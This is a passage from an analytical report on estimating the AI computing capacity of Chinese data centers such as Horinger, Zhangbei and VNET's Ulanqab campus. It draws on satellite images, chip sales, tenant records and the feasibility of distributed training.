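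Building 6 will reportedly have room for 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. At 76 percent occupancy, 76,000 chips would add 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about half an H100 each, which is less than a 910C provides. The campus would gain 63 percent more IT power but only 36 percent more computing capacity. An analyst who tracked only the cooling equipment or counted only chips would overestimate the gain in computing capacity.

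One report suggests that a second phase could eventually bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings. Epoch AI calls that phase unconfirmed, and in August 2026 only Building 6 was under construction.

### How Horinger compares with Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI data center. The August 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives it 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of IT power. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are about 7 percent of Colossus 2's total. Epoch AI reports that Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,475,000, which lowers that figure to 5.5 percent.

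Differences in power explain part of the gap. Horinger's running buildings have 18 percent of Colossus 2's August power figure, and they get only about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt. Colossus 2 gets about 1,180 because its Nvidia B200 and B300 chips do more work for the same electricity. Multiplying 18 percent by 480/1,180 gives the 7 percent.

The estimate for Colossus 2 is more reliable because its owner, SpaceX, described the chips in a financial filing, while Horinger has no comparable filing to confirm its chips. SpaceX's filing lists a first group of about 110,000 processors with 210 megawatts of server power. Multiplying that power by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives the 239 megawatts that Epoch AI recorded for that stage. By June 2026, photographs of the cooling suggested about 850 megawatts for the whole site, 10 percent below the final estimate of 946, so the cooling method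 worked well there.

Uncertainty about Horinger's capacity can't explain the gap. Even the top of the 90 percent interval, 141,000 H100-equivalents, is 13 percent of Colossus 2's August capacity. Horinger is now roughly as large as the world's biggest AI data center was in August 2024, when Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Since then, the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

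In a search across China's major hubs, Cottier and Bye reviewed several of the largest candidates in depth and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, and the other is VNET's campus in Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives the VNET campus 123,000 H100-equivalents now and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. A new Chinese site with 300,000 H100-equivalents would be extraordinary in late 2026, but a year later it may be no larger than VNET's commercial campus, which analysts have watched from the start.

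Less efficient chips also make Chinese sites easier to see. Huawei would need about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power to match Colossus 2's August capacity with Horinger's mix of chips, eight times what the cooling on Horinger's four AI buildings can support. Smuggled chips would make sites harder to see. With the Nvidia chips used in Colossus 2, Huawei could fit Horinger's present capacity into about 69 megawatts, less than the estimated load of Building 5 alone.

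### Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei

A campus can have almost as much power as Horinger but far less computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes six buildings in Zhangbei county, Hebei, where the program favors construction because wind and solar power are plentiful. The buildings have an estimated 169 megawatts of IT power, compared with 170 at Horinger, but only 32,000 H100-equivalents.

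The researchers assume that Alibaba installed Nvidia's slower H20 chips. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 213,211 of them. Each counts as 0.15 of an H100, which gives the total of 32,000 H100 equivalents. Each H20 uses about 790 watts, including its share of servers and networking, so the campus can hold almost twice as many chips as the buildings now running at Horinger. However, an H20 is only about a fifth as fast as a 910C.

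The figure of 213,211 comes from dividing estimated power by assumed power per chip, not from counting chips. Different assumptions about the chips would give very different results for the same six buildings. The table applies the ratios for other sites and chips to Zhangbei's 169 megawatts.

| Chips assumed | H100-equivalents in 169 MW |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, as in the estimate | 32,000 |
| Huawei Ascend, in Horinger's mix | 81,000 |
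| Nvidia H100 | 137,000 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300, as at Colossus 2 | 199,000 |

The highest result is six times the lowest, so the choice of chip matters far more here than the usual uncertainty in the power estimate, which is a factor of 1.4. Sharper photographs wouldn't help identify the chip. Inferring it is safer at Horinger because Huawei, which makes AI chips, says it equipped the campus with its own systems.

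H100-equivalents may also understate Zhangbei's usefulness for inference, because the H20 does comparatively well at it. Peak speed matters more for a large training run, so Zhangbei would be much weaker at training than its electrical power suggests.

Each campus has an estimated cost of $6.4 billion, but the matching figures are not evidence of what the companies paid. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt for every site, regardless of its chips or location. An analyst can't use these figures to find unusual spending in China, because they are calculated from IT power, which is itself estimated from the cooling equipment.

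#### New cooling on old buildings

Alibaba probably refitted existing buildings at Zhangbei. According to data republished by Globaia, workers began adding a new arrangement of chillers to Buildings 1 to 3 in July 2024 and later upgraded Buildings 4 to 6. Alibaba had built data centers near Zhangjiakou, the city that includes Zhangbei, as early as 2016.

A refit is easy to miss in free low-resolution images because it uses no new land and adds no roofs. Planners in a hurry would also probably choose a refit. Dense cooling that suddenly appears on an old storage hall would therefore be a more useful warning than another large shell in Gansu. But Alibaba seems to have upgraded Zhangbei for commercial reasons, so the baseline has to include some refits.

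Electricity statistics could test the estimate. Data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, and at a PUE of 1.34, Zhangbei's six buildings would draw 136 to 181 megawatts. All the data centers in Zhangjiakou together averaged 212 megawatts in 2024. A refit on this scale should therefore raise the city's later figures substantially, even after subtracting what the old servers used. If no increase appeared, the buildings would probably be less full than estimated from their roofs.

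### Whether the equipment is running

Finished cooling equipment shows only what a building could support. To decide whether a building was operating, Cottier and Bye first checked that its cooling, generators and parking areas were complete and that construction had stopped, then looked for movement and heat.

A working cooling tower gives off warm, moist air, which can condense into a visible cloud. In March 2026, vapor appeared above some of the towers on Horinger's Building 1. None was visible over Building 4, which still had a crane above it, so the researchers did not count Building 4 as fully operational.

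Satellite images can show whether a building's fans are turning. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color and leaves colored "ghosts" around the fan. Images from May 2026 show these ghosts at Building 4 and cars in front of it. Epoch AI treated both as signs of operation. The cars are much weaker evidence because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, they show only that staff are probably there.

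In December 2025, some chillers on Zhangbei's Buildings 4 and 5 had snow in their fan openings. A running chiller blows out warm air that would have melted the snow, so Epoch AI inferred that these chillers were off and that others were on. The snow doesn't show how many servers were idle, because buildings in Inner Mongolia and Hebei need less cooling in winter than in July.

Those photographs are also the latest high-resolution images in the Zhangbei record. The researchers expected Buildings 4 to 6 to finish their upgrade by January 3, 2026, and they count the full 169 megawatts from that date. About half of the campus's 32,000 H100-equivalents therefore depends on the work having finished on time. That is a reasonable assumption, but an analyst should treat that half as less certain than capacity in buildings where images show the fans turning.

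Local announcements can fill some of the gaps. According to a government notice, Horinger's Building 2 passed its completion filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allowed another three months for Huawei to install the AI servers and estimated a December start, which an image from that month could confirm.

None of these signs measures how heavily the chips are used. The Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts can count cooling fans but can't determine their speed. Some fans would turn even if a tenant had switched on only a small share of the servers. Images can distinguish a building in use from an empty shell, but they are poor evidence for the low chip use that Chinese newspapers have reported.

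### What the images miss

Training and inference are the hardest to tell apart because they use the same chips, electricity and cooling. Huawei's documents describe the servers at Horinger as suitable for both, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many kinds of users.

TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site for running models rather than training them. At the rates assumed for Horinger's Building 6, the chips would provide about 78,000 H100-equivalents and need about 284 megawatts of IT power. The cooling would look much like that on Horinger's four AI buildings, which can support 286 megawatts. An analyst with photographs of both sites would have no reason to call one a training center and the other an inference center.

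A campus total also does not show that the chips work together, because Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. The largest running building at Horinger has about 40,000 H100-equivalents, half the campus total. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's AI business all use the chips at Colossus 2, so even the world's largest AI data center is not devoted to a single developer's model.

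Some designs hide the cooling equipment that the estimates depend on. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips, according to Epoch AI. The researchers expect such designs to become less practical as servers draw more power. For now, a Chinese roof without fans is weaker evidence than the contrast between Horinger's zones, where the same company used visible cooling on some buildings and left others almost bare.

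Satellite images taken during construction can help when a building's equipment is indoors. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the foundations may show where the rows of racks will stand before the roof goes on. An analyst must already have bought an image from those months or find one in an archive. Recent high-resolution images can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and clouds may hide the site on the day the analyst needs to see.

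Small sites are much harder to find. The Federation's author concentrated on data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may be inside ordinary commercial buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. It cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites. At smaller scales, large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses can have similar loads. Searching satellite images would therefore be a poor way to find a 10,000-chip site, although such a site would have only an eighth of Horinger's estimated capacity.

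In the United States, air quality permits for diesel generators make up for some of these weaknesses. Operators must obtain them, and they often list the number of generators, their capacity and the site's owner. For one building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources and got estimates from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power before settling on 147. Local governments elsewhere may publish much less. In China, analysts can seldom rely on such documents, so the Horinger study used company statements, a local completion notice and estimated chip sales.

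Thermal images may eventually give a better idea of how much power a site uses. In March 2026, SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite that can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using such images to look for heat from roofs, chillers and substations. Repeated readings might reveal that a supposedly full building was barely running, but they could not identify the chips inside or the work those chips were doing.

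## What tenant, purchasing and chip records reveal

Analysts have to search records to learn who uses a data center and with which chips. Landlords report leases to investors, builders file plans with local governments, AI companies advertise jobs, and chipmakers disclose sales. These records seldom cover a whole site. For example, a landlord may give the size of a lease without naming the customer, and a chipmaker may disclose a large order without identifying the building it went to.

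### How analysts identify users and chips

Cambricon, a chipmaker listed in Shanghai, earned 79.1 percent of its 2024 revenue from one customer that it didn't name. Epoch AI worked out from Cambricon's next annual report that the company had made about 25,000 units of its main AI chip that year. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly bought about 20,000 of them, or 80 percent. The two percentages are so close that ByteDance was probably the unnamed customer, but they don't show where it put the chips.

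AI developers' descriptions of their models can sometimes help identify the chips they used. Meituan, a food delivery company, said it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It didn't name the chips but said each had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that this rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes. The older 910B, which has 64, or a similar chip is a better fit.

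Job advertisements can reveal a data center's location. In April 2026, DeepSeek advertised several senior posts in Ulanqab, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). Months later, Bloomberg reported on a gigawatt data center there. The skills listed in advertisements also hint at which chips a company uses. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six companies, including DeepSeek, Z.AI and ByteDance, and concludes that Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives.

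An interview can connect a place, a chip and a use, but it is hard to check. A private data center executive told Stokols in 2024 that his firm had set up a subsidiary in Qingyang, the program's cluster in Gansu. Stokols reports that the subsidiary was likely being used to train AI models on Nvidia chips that American rules bar from China. This is one unnamed person's account and gives no number of chips, but it is a more direct lead than anything in Qingyang's rack targets.

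Records are usually most reliable when people make them for some purpose other than promoting a site. A builder needs a completion filing before it can open a building, and the notice of one such filing at Horinger helped date a Huawei building to within a few months. A company's announcement of the world's largest AI facility is less reliable because the company is looking for tenants.

### VNET's campus in Ulanqab

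VNET openly discusses its Bayin campus, one of the largest AI data centers in China, but no outsider has confirmed who uses it. Epoch AI estimates, mostly from satellite images and chip sales, that the campus has 221 megawatts of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips, but marks both entries as speculative.

VNET signed an agreement with the Ulanqab government in March 2024, as workers were clearing the land at Bayin. Epoch AI estimates that Building 1 started running in July 2025 with 38 megawatts, that two more buildings brought the total to 171 megawatts in November, and that a fourth brought it to 221 in December. For each building, the researchers took the month in which it looked structurally complete and added three months for installing equipment. These dates are less certain than the ones for Horinger, where they saw fans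 turning.

Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) gives an earlier date, October 2024, for the start of the first phase. But images from February 2025 show five buildings under construction, none with a finished roof. Xinhua may have meant an older part of VNET's base in the city, or a first phase that doesn't correspond to the buildings Epoch AI tracks.

Electricity use in Ulanqab is consistent with the later dates. At a PUE of 1.2 and a typical load, Bayin's four buildings would draw between 160 and 210 megawatts. Data services in the city drew about 420 megawatts more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The campus could account for two-fifths to half of that increase, but other new data centers could account for that share just as well.

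#### What VNET says about training

VNET describes the campus as oriented toward large language models and says that it handles training-related requests. This is better evidence of training than overhead photographs, since a landlord that designs halls for a customer usually has some idea of how the customer will use them. But "training-related" could cover a frontier run on all the chips at once, or dozens of customers fine-tuning existing models on a few hundred chips each. VNET also has a reason to advertise the more prestigious use, because it plans 10 gigawatts of such sites by 2036 and needs tenants for them.

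#### Which chips it holds

The type of chip is as uncertain as the tenant. Epoch AI assumes the site uses Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, so it would need about 162,000 of them to reach 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that Huawei sold about 50,000 910Cs in 2024 and 600,000 in 2025. At an even pace, that would be about 450,000 by the end of August 2025, roughly the latest that chips could be sold and still be running in December. Bayin would then have received 36 percent of them. That seems a lot for a landlord's campus, given that Huawei's own flagship site had only about 105,000 running eight months later, in August 2026.

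The estimate may still be right if the buildings filled up slowly. Bayin would then account for 18 percent of the 907,000 910Cs sold by March 2026. The tenant may also have brought other hardware. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s before the United States banned them in 2025, and the same 221 megawatts of H20s would provide only about 42,000 H100-equivalents. The tenant's name would therefore help identify the hardware as well as its use, because a company's past purchases are a guide to what it installs.

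### China's biggest tenant

ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the 24 gigawatts of data center capacity that developers have delivered in China, and it rents nearly all of what it occupies, according to Everlyn and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. Its share comes to almost 5 gigawatts, so if ByteDance does use the Bayin campus, the campus accounts for less than 5 percent of the company's capacity.

A landlord's name is nearly useless for telling what a building is used for. ByteDance may rent one hall to store videos, another to train models and a third to run its chatbot Doubao, which has 345 million monthly users. Even a confirmed lease to ByteDance would leave all three uses possible.

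The records that would distinguish frontier AI training sites from other data centers are mostly private. ByteDance is privately held, so it files no annual report, and several of the largest data center landlords have never listed either. GDS and VNET, the only two Chinese data center landlords listed in the United States, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026, and American filings don't cover the rest. SemiAnalysis identifies tenants building by building, but it sells that information to subscribers, and outsiders can't easily check it.

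### AI developers move into the hub

Some AI developers now want sites of their own. A Bloomberg story published in The Star in September 2026 placed DeepSeek's and Z.AI's gigawatt sites "in the area", but other reports complicate that account.

*DeepSeek.* China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reported in August that DeepSeek was in talks with local officials, but that neither side had committed to a data center. The company was leasing a limited amount of equipment from local providers. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which relays Bloomberg, says the site could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan. Caixin Global, however, lists DeepSeek among the companies that have already built computing infrastructure in Ulanqab. China Daily's account is probably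 more accurate about that summer, because it is more specific and cites several sources.

The Huawei chips DeepSeek currently uses also draw far less than a gigawatt. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, its founder said the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000. Cunningham estimates that this many chips would draw about 23 megawatts and could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current requests, with some capacity left for refining models after their initial training.

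TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reported in July that part of the site was running. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, the company will use the facility to train its GLM models. Both outlets rely on Bloomberg, which cited one person familiar with the matter, and neither gives a location. The Star's "in the area" may mean the surroundings of Ulanqab, but the sentence before it is about all of northern and northwestern China, so Z.ai's site could be in another province.

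The energy company Envision has finished a 120,000-square-meter building in Ulanqab, which it calls the world's largest single AI computing facility. It told China Daily that the building can run a million AI chips in parallel and deliver at least a million petaflops. All of Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, Xinhua reported. Even if Envision counts at 8-bit precision, which would halve its figure on the official scale, the building's claimed computing power would exceed the region's total. The million chips must be the building's capacity, and China Daily names no customer that has installed any there.

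| Site | Planned | Built | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin | 700 MW of IT power by late 2027 | Four buildings, more under construction | About 221 MW, estimated |
| DeepSeek | About 1 GW | No commitment as of August 2026 | A limited amount of leased equipment |
| Z.AI | 1 GW class | Reportedly complete | Part of the site, size unknown |
| Envision | Room for 1 million chips | One building of 120,000 square meters | No chips reported |

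Adding up the "planned" column would give several gigawatts of AI capacity. The only estimate of running capacity in the table is 221 megawatts.

#### What a hub location now means

Large data centers in Ulanqab now more often than not hold something other than the backups and ordinary servers that the 2021 plan intended for western hubs. Assuming that a western site followed the plan made some sense until about 2023. Caixin Global reports that most of the city's 84 projects are intelligent computing centers, and Xinhua counted 22 computing projects under construction in one development zone, with nearly 30,000 workers. A frontier training site could be among them without standing out.

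A hub address alone therefore can't clear or incriminate a site. If Z.AI trains its best models at a gigawatt site in Inner Mongolia, the building is for AI chips and may well be a frontier training site, but the simplest explanation is that a private company wants cheap power for its main product. DeepSeek advertised its jobs there publicly. A baseline for late 2026 has to include at least two AI developers that want gigawatt-scale sites and have no crash program behind them.

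### Chip sales as a ceiling

A finished shell with dense cooling still needs chips, and China has a limited number. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 Ascend 910Bs by the end of March 2026. With the conversion rates used for Horinger and in ChinaTalk's count, the total is:

907,000 × 0.76 + 600,000 × 0.34 ≈ 893,000 H100-equivalents

That is less than the 1,112,000 that Colossus 2 alone had in August. Huawei's customers could have filled eight sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each with these chips, but only by leaving none for universities, banks or city computing centers. Horinger had taken about 11 percent of the 910Cs by August 2026 and is still below 100,000 H100-equivalents.

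The limit is even clearer in terms of power. Horinger has 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per 910C. On the generous assumption that a 910B needs as much, all 1.5 million chips would use about 2.3 gigawatts, or about a tenth of the existing capacity that SemiAnalysis counts in China.

The same arithmetic can test announcements. If Z.AI's gigawatt is total power and the site meets the hubs' PUE limit of 1.2, it would have about 830 megawatts for computing. That is enough for some 555,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 61 percent of all those sold by March. Z.AI hasn't named its chip supplier and may use several, but it is still hard to believe that the site is full, which is consistent with the report that only part of it is running. Envision's million chips would be two-thirds of all the 910Bs and 910Cs Huawei had sold.

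#### How firm the ceiling is

Huawei doesn't publish its sales, so Epoch AI combines estimates from outside analysts. They disagree by a factor of two about the most important number, how many 910Cs were made in 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates 653,000, the brokerage Bernstein 350,000 and Bloomberg about 300,000. Epoch AI uses about 600,000 because SemiAnalysis explained its method in more detail. If Bloomberg is right, the total by March 2026 would be closer to 600,000, and Horinger's share would rise from 11 percent to about 17 percent.

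Epoch AI's own figures also seem somewhat inconsistent. Sales of about 650,000 910Cs by the end of 2025 and 907,000 three months later would mean more than 250,000 sales in one quarter, well above the average pace of 2025. Epoch AI may instead have raised its estimate for earlier quarters.

The ceiling also rises each year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Half of them are 950PRs, which use slower memory and are designed for the stage of inference that processes the user's request. Only about 320,000 are 950DTs, which DeepSeek reportedly wants. DeepSeek's plan for at least 160,000 would take half of that year's 950DTs, and Huawei's next building at Horinger has room for another 100,000. Both sites are due to open in 2027 or 2028, so Huawei's 2027 output will matter more than its 2026 output.

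High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data, limits production. Huawei stockpiled foreign memory in 2024 and 2025, and in Epoch AI's model it uses up the last of that stock in 2026. Chinese factories can supply enough memory for about 240,000 950DTs, and smuggled memory accounts for the other 80,000. Memory imports are therefore also worth watching, because they limit how many AI data centers can open a year later, regardless of how much construction is under way in Ulanqab.

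By ChinaTalk's count, nine Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei had supplied about 200,000 H100-equivalents in total. Cunningham notes that different makers' chips can't simply be combined in one tightly connected training run, because they use different software and networks. But the other makers' chips can take over inference and experiments, which frees Huawei's chips for training.

#### The size of a serious training run

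The ceiling tightly constrains only sites on the American scale. Meituan's 50,000 chips, if they were 910Bs, were equivalent to about 17,000 H100s, a fifth of Horinger's total. Cunningham estimates that the final LongCat run took about 33 days and 10 trillion trillion operations, 2 percent of the number used to train Grok 4. LongCat is competent but well behind the best models.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is a harder case because some Western commentators call it a frontier-class model. Cunningham estimates that it needed about 24 trillion trillion operations, only 5 percent of Grok 4's total. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used, so he used Meituan's figure, and his estimate could be quite inaccurate. He concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support a program on that scale. The experiments before the final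 training run may use four times as much computing as the run itself.

Huawei's 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100, so a site with 100,000 of them would match about 50,000 H100s and need less than 180 megawatts. Huawei's expected 2026 output of the chip would fill three such sites. Chip records can therefore rule out a dozen hidden copies of Colossus 2 with some confidence, but not a few extra sites able to train a model like K3.

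These records may also be the best place to look for a crash program. Officials in a hurry could order new buildings within months, but they couldn't double Huawei's supply of memory, so they would have to take chips from customers who expected them. Signs would include delayed deliveries to Alibaba or China Mobile, canceled tenders and a sudden rise in rental prices, and some of these would be hard to keep out of company accounts.

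### How Nvidia chips loosen the limit

None of these calculations includes Nvidia's chips. Almost half of the 460,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to legal imports are H20s. The only legal imports close to the H100's speed were about 116,000 H800s, all sold before October 2023.

More Nvidia chips may reach China, since the United States licensed sales of the H200 there in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that none had shipped, because American regulators require Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing has told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

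Smuggling is the larger unknown. ChinaTalk's median estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be enough for more than five sites the size of Horinger, and the top of its range, 1.35 million, for almost seventeen. A single case can change such estimates substantially. The 2025 estimate rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

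Smuggled chips also tend to be fast, since slow hardware is rarely worth the risk. An Nvidia B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so a site with 40,000 B200s would match 100,000 H100s using about 85 megawatts of IT power. It could fit into a single building. Nvidia would not help the owner when chips failed, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how much of the smuggled supply is usable in large clusters. Smugglers' customers are also scattered, so the owner would still have to collect tens of thousands of chips in one place after they entered the country.

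### The desert data centers

In 2025, Bloomberg reporters went through investment approvals, tenders and company filings and found plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts (*China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*). According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, about 80,500 of the chips were meant for one compound in Yiwu, a county in Xinjiang, and the rest for 38 other projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai. One developer, Nyocor, planned 625 servers with eight H100s each, starting with 250 servers.

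If all 80,500 chips arrived in Yiwu, they would nearly equal Horinger's present capacity and need about 99 megawatts of IT power. Neither Xinjiang nor Qinghai is one of the program's hubs.

The plans didn't explain how anyone would get the chips. People familiar with American investigations told Bloomberg they hadn't known about the construction in Xinjiang. They believed there were banned chips in China, but knew of no smuggling network able to buy more than 100,000 of them and send them to one place. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed that many, that it could do so, or that smaller quantities had gone to central sites. Its reporters saw construction under way in Yiwu. Eight data center operators there ignored or refused their interview requests, or agreed and then canceled.

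The officials' doubts look reasonable given the smuggling estimates. ChinaTalk puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. At 140,000, the desert projects would have needed more than 80 percent of a year's smuggled supply, when AI companies across China wanted the same chips.

Developers may have written "H100" into applications simply because a well-known chip makes it easier to convince officials and investors. The approval describes the planned project, and the developer can end up buying different chips. Reuters' *Major China AI Data Center Built Without Nividia Chips* (September 2025) described a $390 million center that China Unicom had built in Qinghai with chips from Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

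C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates security threats through public records, also found references to American and Taiwanese technology in Xinjiang government documents about data centers from 2024 and 2025. These references support Bloomberg's reading of the plans but don't show that any chips were delivered. C4ADS also reports that China Telecom's Xinjiang branch, which runs at least four data centers, serves organizations designated as military or intelligence agencies. Those organizations may be using it for ordinary services such as email and storage.

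The investigation showed that tender documents open to any reader of Chinese had revealed a planned site with tens of thousands of AI chips before people close to the American investigations knew about it. But a document that lists 80,500 chips is evidence only of a plan to buy them. Delivery would show up in customs cases, server invoices or the power bill.

### Capacity that the western hubs would never show

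A search that follows the program's map has gaps beyond Xinjiang and Qinghai. Stokols mentions a "massive" new data center in Datong, built by Chindata, a private landlord. Datong is close to Ulanqab and Zhangjiakou and has the same cool, dry climate, but it is in Shanxi province, which has no hub. Comparing construction in the clusters with the government's targets would therefore miss this data center, even though Datong offers a tenant practically the same location.

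Leased capacity abroad is a much bigger omission. SemiAnalysis expects large Chinese internet companies to double the data center capacity they rent in other countries between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 gigawatts. That implies roughly 2 gigawatts now, about as much as all of Huawei's 910-series chips would need. The estimate doesn't include the hundreds of thousands of GPUs these companies rent from Western cloud providers.

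Chips abroad are also newer, since American rules allow data centers in Malaysia to buy chips that those in China can't. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can remotely use a total of 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty is a chip cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing goes to Chinese firms, and none would say. ChinaTalk recommends requiring the providers to identify their customers to the U.S. government.

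If ByteDance trained its best model in Johor, even a perfect survey of Inner Mongolia would miss the site. A crash program run from Beijing would probably avoid this arrangement, because a secret national project would then depend on chips owned by an American company, which Washington could order to switch them off.

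## Whether scattered data centers can train one model

Analysts usually take scattered construction as a sign of ordinary use, because developers have normally kept each training run within one site. But if a developer could train one model across ten medium-sized data centers, a crash program would not need any building large enough to stand out. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls such a run "distributed training" when one organization coordinates the chips at several distant sites, as a state-run effort probably would.

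### Why training needs a fast connection

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and compute a small change to each of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers). The simplest way to use two sites is to give each one a full copy of the model and half the batch. The sites then exchange and average their changes, so both copies are identical again before the next step. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings in this way.

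The size of each update depends on the size of the model. A trillion parameters at two bytes each make an update of 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes 40 seconds. If the chips take 5 seconds to process a batch, roughly what Epoch AI assumes for a very large future run, they will spend almost 90 percent of their time waiting.

Distance adds very little to this wait, because a signal takes only about 7.5 milliseconds to get from Guizhou to Shanghai. Adding capacity would help far more than shortening the route. Epoch AI's target is to keep waiting to 5 percent of computing time, or a quarter of a second per step here. Meeting that target would take about 64 terabits per second, 160 times the capacity of the 400-gigabit link. On Epoch AI's assumptions, one pair of optical fibers can carry 51 terabits per second, so two pairs would be enough.

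Epoch AI worked through a much larger case, in which 23 American sites with a combined 10 gigawatts train a 72-trillion-parameter model over a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. Each link would need 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Communication between sites would add at most 5 days to a 100-day run, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the data centers' construction cost. Nobody has tried this, and the calculation assumes identical Nvidia racks at every site, but it is still a good reason to doubt that distance alone limits a frontier run to one campus.

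Adding chips makes the problem harder because, as Epoch AI points out in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, more data then has to move every second. A bigger group finishes each batch sooner, but the update stays the same size. Developers can use larger batches to compensate, though beyond a certain size the extra text barely improves the update.

Some traffic can't leave the building. Developers often split a single calculation among several chips, which then need each other's results within microseconds, and light travels only about 200 meters through fiber in a microsecond. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories and a network research institute in Jiangsu, describes a system that keeps this traffic inside individual servers.

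One design for the long links gives each site some of the model's layers and has it pass intermediate results to the next site. Each transfer is a few gigabytes, and by one estimate, a link of tens of gigabits per second is enough. But a site can't start on a piece of text until the previous site has finished with it, so its chips sit idle unless other pieces are ready. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a test of a similar design on 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centers, which is too few chips to show how it would work with 100,000.

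### Exchanging updates less often

Developers can also use a family of methods called DiLoCo, in which each site takes many training steps by itself and then sends only the net change. The sites can also round each number they send from 16 bits to 4, which cuts the data to a quarter. The table shows the effect on the trillion-parameter example, assuming 5 seconds of computing per step and no computing during transfers.

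| Exchange | Transfer time at 400 gigabits per second | Waiting per 100 seconds of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit | 40 seconds | 800 seconds |
| Every 24 steps, 16-bit | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Every 24 steps, 4-bit | 10 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Every 100 steps, 4-bit | 10 seconds | 2 seconds |

Real systems can do better, because software can send one update while the chips work on the next. In simulations with two and eight data centers, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found that its method needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than exchanging updates at every step. The paper also reports a test with eight groups of chips spread across regions, and suggests using the method to "scavenge compute across regions". That would suit a government that controlled spare capacity in several hubs but had no single huge site.

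The copies of the model drift apart while the sites work alone, so averaging their changes can produce a worse update than if the sites had trained together. If the copies drift too far, training can become unstable. Each site also needs enough memory for a full copy, which rules out the smallest centers.

Some work is easier to split between sites. Epoch AI expects developers to spend much of their future computing on generating training data and on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Distant sites can produce answers independently, but answers that arrive late come from an older version of the model. Zhang Han reported in slides for the machine learning conference ICLR that such delays make training less stable. Zhang's algorithm reduced the problem, while a competing method still risked instability at a delay of 64 steps.

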